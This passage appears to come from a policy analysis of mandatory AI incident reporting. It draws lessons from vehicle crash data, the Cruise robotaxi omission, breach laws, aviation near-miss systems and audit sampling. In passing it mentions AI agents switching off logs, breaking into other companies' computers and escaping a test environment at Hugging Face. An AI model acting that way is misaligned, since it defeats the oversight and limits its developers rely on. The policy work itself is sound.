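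The data were difficult to interpret. The first release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance, and Tesla accounted for 273. Tesla had many more cars with these systems on the road than most of its competitors, and its cars sent crash data to the company automatically. Other manufacturers often knew about a crash only if a customer complained. NHTSA warned that the figures weren't adjusted for miles driven and weren't suitable for comparing companies. Some crashes also appeared more than once, and companies could withhold parts of their crash descriptions as confidential business information.

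The same distortion would affect AI incident reports under either House bill, because the company with the best monitoring would file the most.

In June 2025 NHTSA relaxed the order. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed towing, and they must report minor crashes of fully automated cars only if property damage exceeds $1,000. These changes reduce paperwork but make it harder to compare crash totals from before and after the change. A fall in the total may reflect the new definitions more than safer cars. Commerce would face the same problem if it changed its definition of a reportable AI incident, so it should define a small core of events, such as the theft of model weights, the same way every year.

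A mandatory report can also omit the most important fact. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging. The company later paid the agency a $1.5 million civil penalty and another $500,000 to resolve a criminal case over a false report. Officials could prove the omission because the car had recorded video. Officials enforcing an AI reporting law would need a similar record, which is a good reason to require developers to preserve an agent's logs as soon as they suspect an incident.

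### Data breaches

Most of this evidence concerns whether organisations report, not whether reporting reduces harm. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) studies harm directly. US states adopted breach-notification laws at different times, so the paper compares changes in identity theft in states with a law to changes in states that didn't yet have one. Using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, it estimates that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

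The estimate has weaknesses because many victims never complain to the Commission, and some who do don't know how the thief got their details. Large companies may also have notified customers nationwide once a few states required it, which would make the laws look less effective than they were.

Even so, the study gives only indirect support to the House bills. Breach laws help partly because victims who are notified can watch their accounts or cancel their cards. Neither bill would require developers to notify victims, so the study supports adding that duty more than it supports the bills as written. Breach laws also give companies a reason to improve their security, because disclosure is embarrassing. Confidential reports give them a much weaker reason.

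### Who pays for disclosure

The economic argument for mandatory reporting is that a company can bear the cost of disclosure while others receive the benefit. Suppose that reporting a flaw would cost a developer $50 million in lost business but let five competitors save $20 million each by fixing the same flaw. Reporting would save the competitors $100 million in total, but the developer would lose $50 million.

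In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn that while reporting remains mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny from officials than those that cooperate less. They also point to a large gap between what companies and governments know about the technology.

Companies sometimes share information about incidents voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of their incidents, partly to protect their reputations. A small group of developers can also trade warnings, since each expects something in return. Six developers have agreed to do so through the Frontier Model Forum, though Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) finds that the details of how they use the agreement are unclear.

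A legal duty to report gives organizations more reason to do so only if someone can detect an omission. The hospitals that ignored their duty in ten of 15 cases presumably didn't expect anyone to check. Cruise's omission came to light because there was a video and an injured pedestrian. An AI agent that switches off a log inside a company injures no one, so a failure to report it would be harder to detect.

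A duty can also discourage a company from looking for incidents. Imagine that better monitoring would cost a developer $20 million a year and uncover six more serious incidents. Each discovery saves the company $5 million by preventing a repeat, but the company must then bear the cost of any report. (These figures are invented.)

| Rule | Cost of each report | Gain from six discoveries | Is the monitoring worth $20 million? |
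|---|---|---|---|
| No duty, and the company tells nobody | Nothing | $30 million | Yes |
| Duty to report | $3 million | $12 million | No |
| Duty to report, with limits on use | $1 million | $24 million | Yes |

In the second row, the company learns less because of the duty, and the government learns nothing more. Monitoring stops being worthwhile once each report costs more than about $1.7 million. The effect could be smaller in reality, because a company also wants to avoid a disaster that would cost far more than $5 million.

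Arnold and Llerena warn that if a report is due only when a risk assessment finds something, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a company can avoid reporting by doing a poor assessment or skipping it. They recommend minimum requirements for assessments, and suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports so that a developer doesn't suffer for finding its own problems.

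### Checking for missing reports

Audits are the most direct way to address concealment and poor monitoring. An auditor could sample an AI developer's records, find incidents independently, and see how many the company had reported, as the inspector general did with hospitals. Serious incidents are rare, so a random sample of transcripts would contain almost none. The hospital study dealt with this by screening records before doctors read them. Auditors could similarly concentrate on agents that had internet access or had triggered an alarm, and review a smaller random sample to check whether the screening missed incidents.

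Comparing two independent searches can help estimate how many incidents both missed. Suppose a company finds 20 serious incidents in a month's records. Auditors search the same records without seeing the company's list and find 15, ten of which are on the list. Since the auditors found half of the company's incidents, they seem to find about half of all incidents, so the total would be about 30. The two searches together found 25, which leaves about five undiscovered.

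The true total would be higher than 30 if both searches missed many of the same incidents, as they would if the company and the auditor used the same AI model to flag suspicious transcripts. The auditor should therefore use a different method, and someone other than the company should choose the records.

Protected near-miss reporting can capture what an audit may miss, such as why staff had stopped trusting a safeguard's alarms before it failed. NASA's system collects this knowledge because it accepts reports from individuals. An AI equivalent could accept reports directly from developers' thousands of employees, which would give officials an independent check on what the companies filed. Those employees would need protection from dismissal as well as from government penalties, and NASA's immunity covers only the penalties.

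### What AI researchers recommend

GovAI's September 2026 brief, by Zaheed Kara, examines where state and EU duties fall short and uses the Hugging Face attack as an illustration. Besides compulsory near-miss reports and coverage of internal models, it recommends:

- independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- more reliable ways to identify whose agent was responsible
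- rules on which data developers must preserve
- trials of *safe harbours*, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly
- plans to fix each failure, with checks that the developer has carried them out, and a way to share lessons across the industry

Attribution matters because Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before the public learned whose agents were responsible. Trials also seem the right approach to safe harbours, because there is little evidence on what protection companies, as opposed to aircraft pilots, need before they will be candid.

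Arnold and Llerena would define reportable incidents by how much they are likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. An unexpected event or a failed safeguard would then count even if nobody could yet prove "deception" or "loss of control", so a company would not have to settle the hardest question before reporting. As a legal test, however, this definition is vague, and officials would need to give examples of what counts. For an incident like the one at Hugging Face, they suggest a brief notice if a full report would interfere with containment, followed by a thorough account. That account should explain how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the prompts pushed the models towards the behaviour, and whether similar incidents had come before.

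*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends mandatory reports in a standard format, with deadlines ranging from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the least severe. It also recommends that governments support independent databases that they can use to check companies' reports. The hospital studies support the standard format, since narrow and inconsistent definitions of harm were a large part of the problem in hospitals.

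*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues for a legal duty to report incidents because it considers frontier AI a "security-critical" sector, like civilian nuclear power and aviation. However, its proposed regime covers only incidents that occur after a model is deployed. That scope is now too narrow, because an unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face in 2026.

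CSET's 2024 brief recommends automated data collection, which could make reporting rely less on employees to recognise an incident. For example, a developer's systems could save the relevant records whenever an agent connected unexpectedly to the internet. Companies with better monitoring will likely appear to have more incidents as a result, as Tesla's crash figures show.

Much of this research relies on analogies to other industries, including the nine case studies in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Analogies are useful for designing a reporting system but not for estimating how many more incidents Commerce would hear about. That paper excludes security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system, so its findings don't directly address stolen weights.

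### Combining the two

Many of these proposals point towards requiring companies to report serious incidents and letting them choose whether to report the rest. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes one version. Companies would have to report events such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and could choose to report near misses and operational failures.

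Aviation is the best argument for requiring reports of accidents and keeping reports of near misses voluntary, because a crash is much easier to define than an uneasy feeling about an air traffic control clearance. A requirement to report every near miss would also be hard to enforce, since an outsider would have to prove that something almost happened.

Mandatory reporting for AI shouldn't be limited to incidents that cause deaths. Stolen weights and an agent breaking into another company's computers are both serious and fairly easy to recognise, so reporting them should be compulsory even if nobody is hurt. Making reporting voluntary for all near misses would also be riskier in AI than in aviation. NASA loses little information if one pilot doesn't report, but an AI developer that doesn't report might be the only company with a particular kind of model.

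GovAI's case for mandatory reporting is therefore strong for the most serious near misses, though category (F) of Moran's bill would cover only those where luck alone prevented an incident. Reporting of lesser near misses could remain voluntary, with a protected channel for individual employees.

Commerce could also find out whether the duty worked. Either bill would give it 180 days to prepare, during which it could ask a few developers to let auditors sample their records and count how many incidents the government had heard about. The auditors could repeat the count a year after the duty began. Monitoring will probably improve over that period even without the law, so they should compare incidents that the law covers with similar ones that it doesn't, as the inspector general did with the hospitals. If reporting rose equally for both, the law caused little of the increase.
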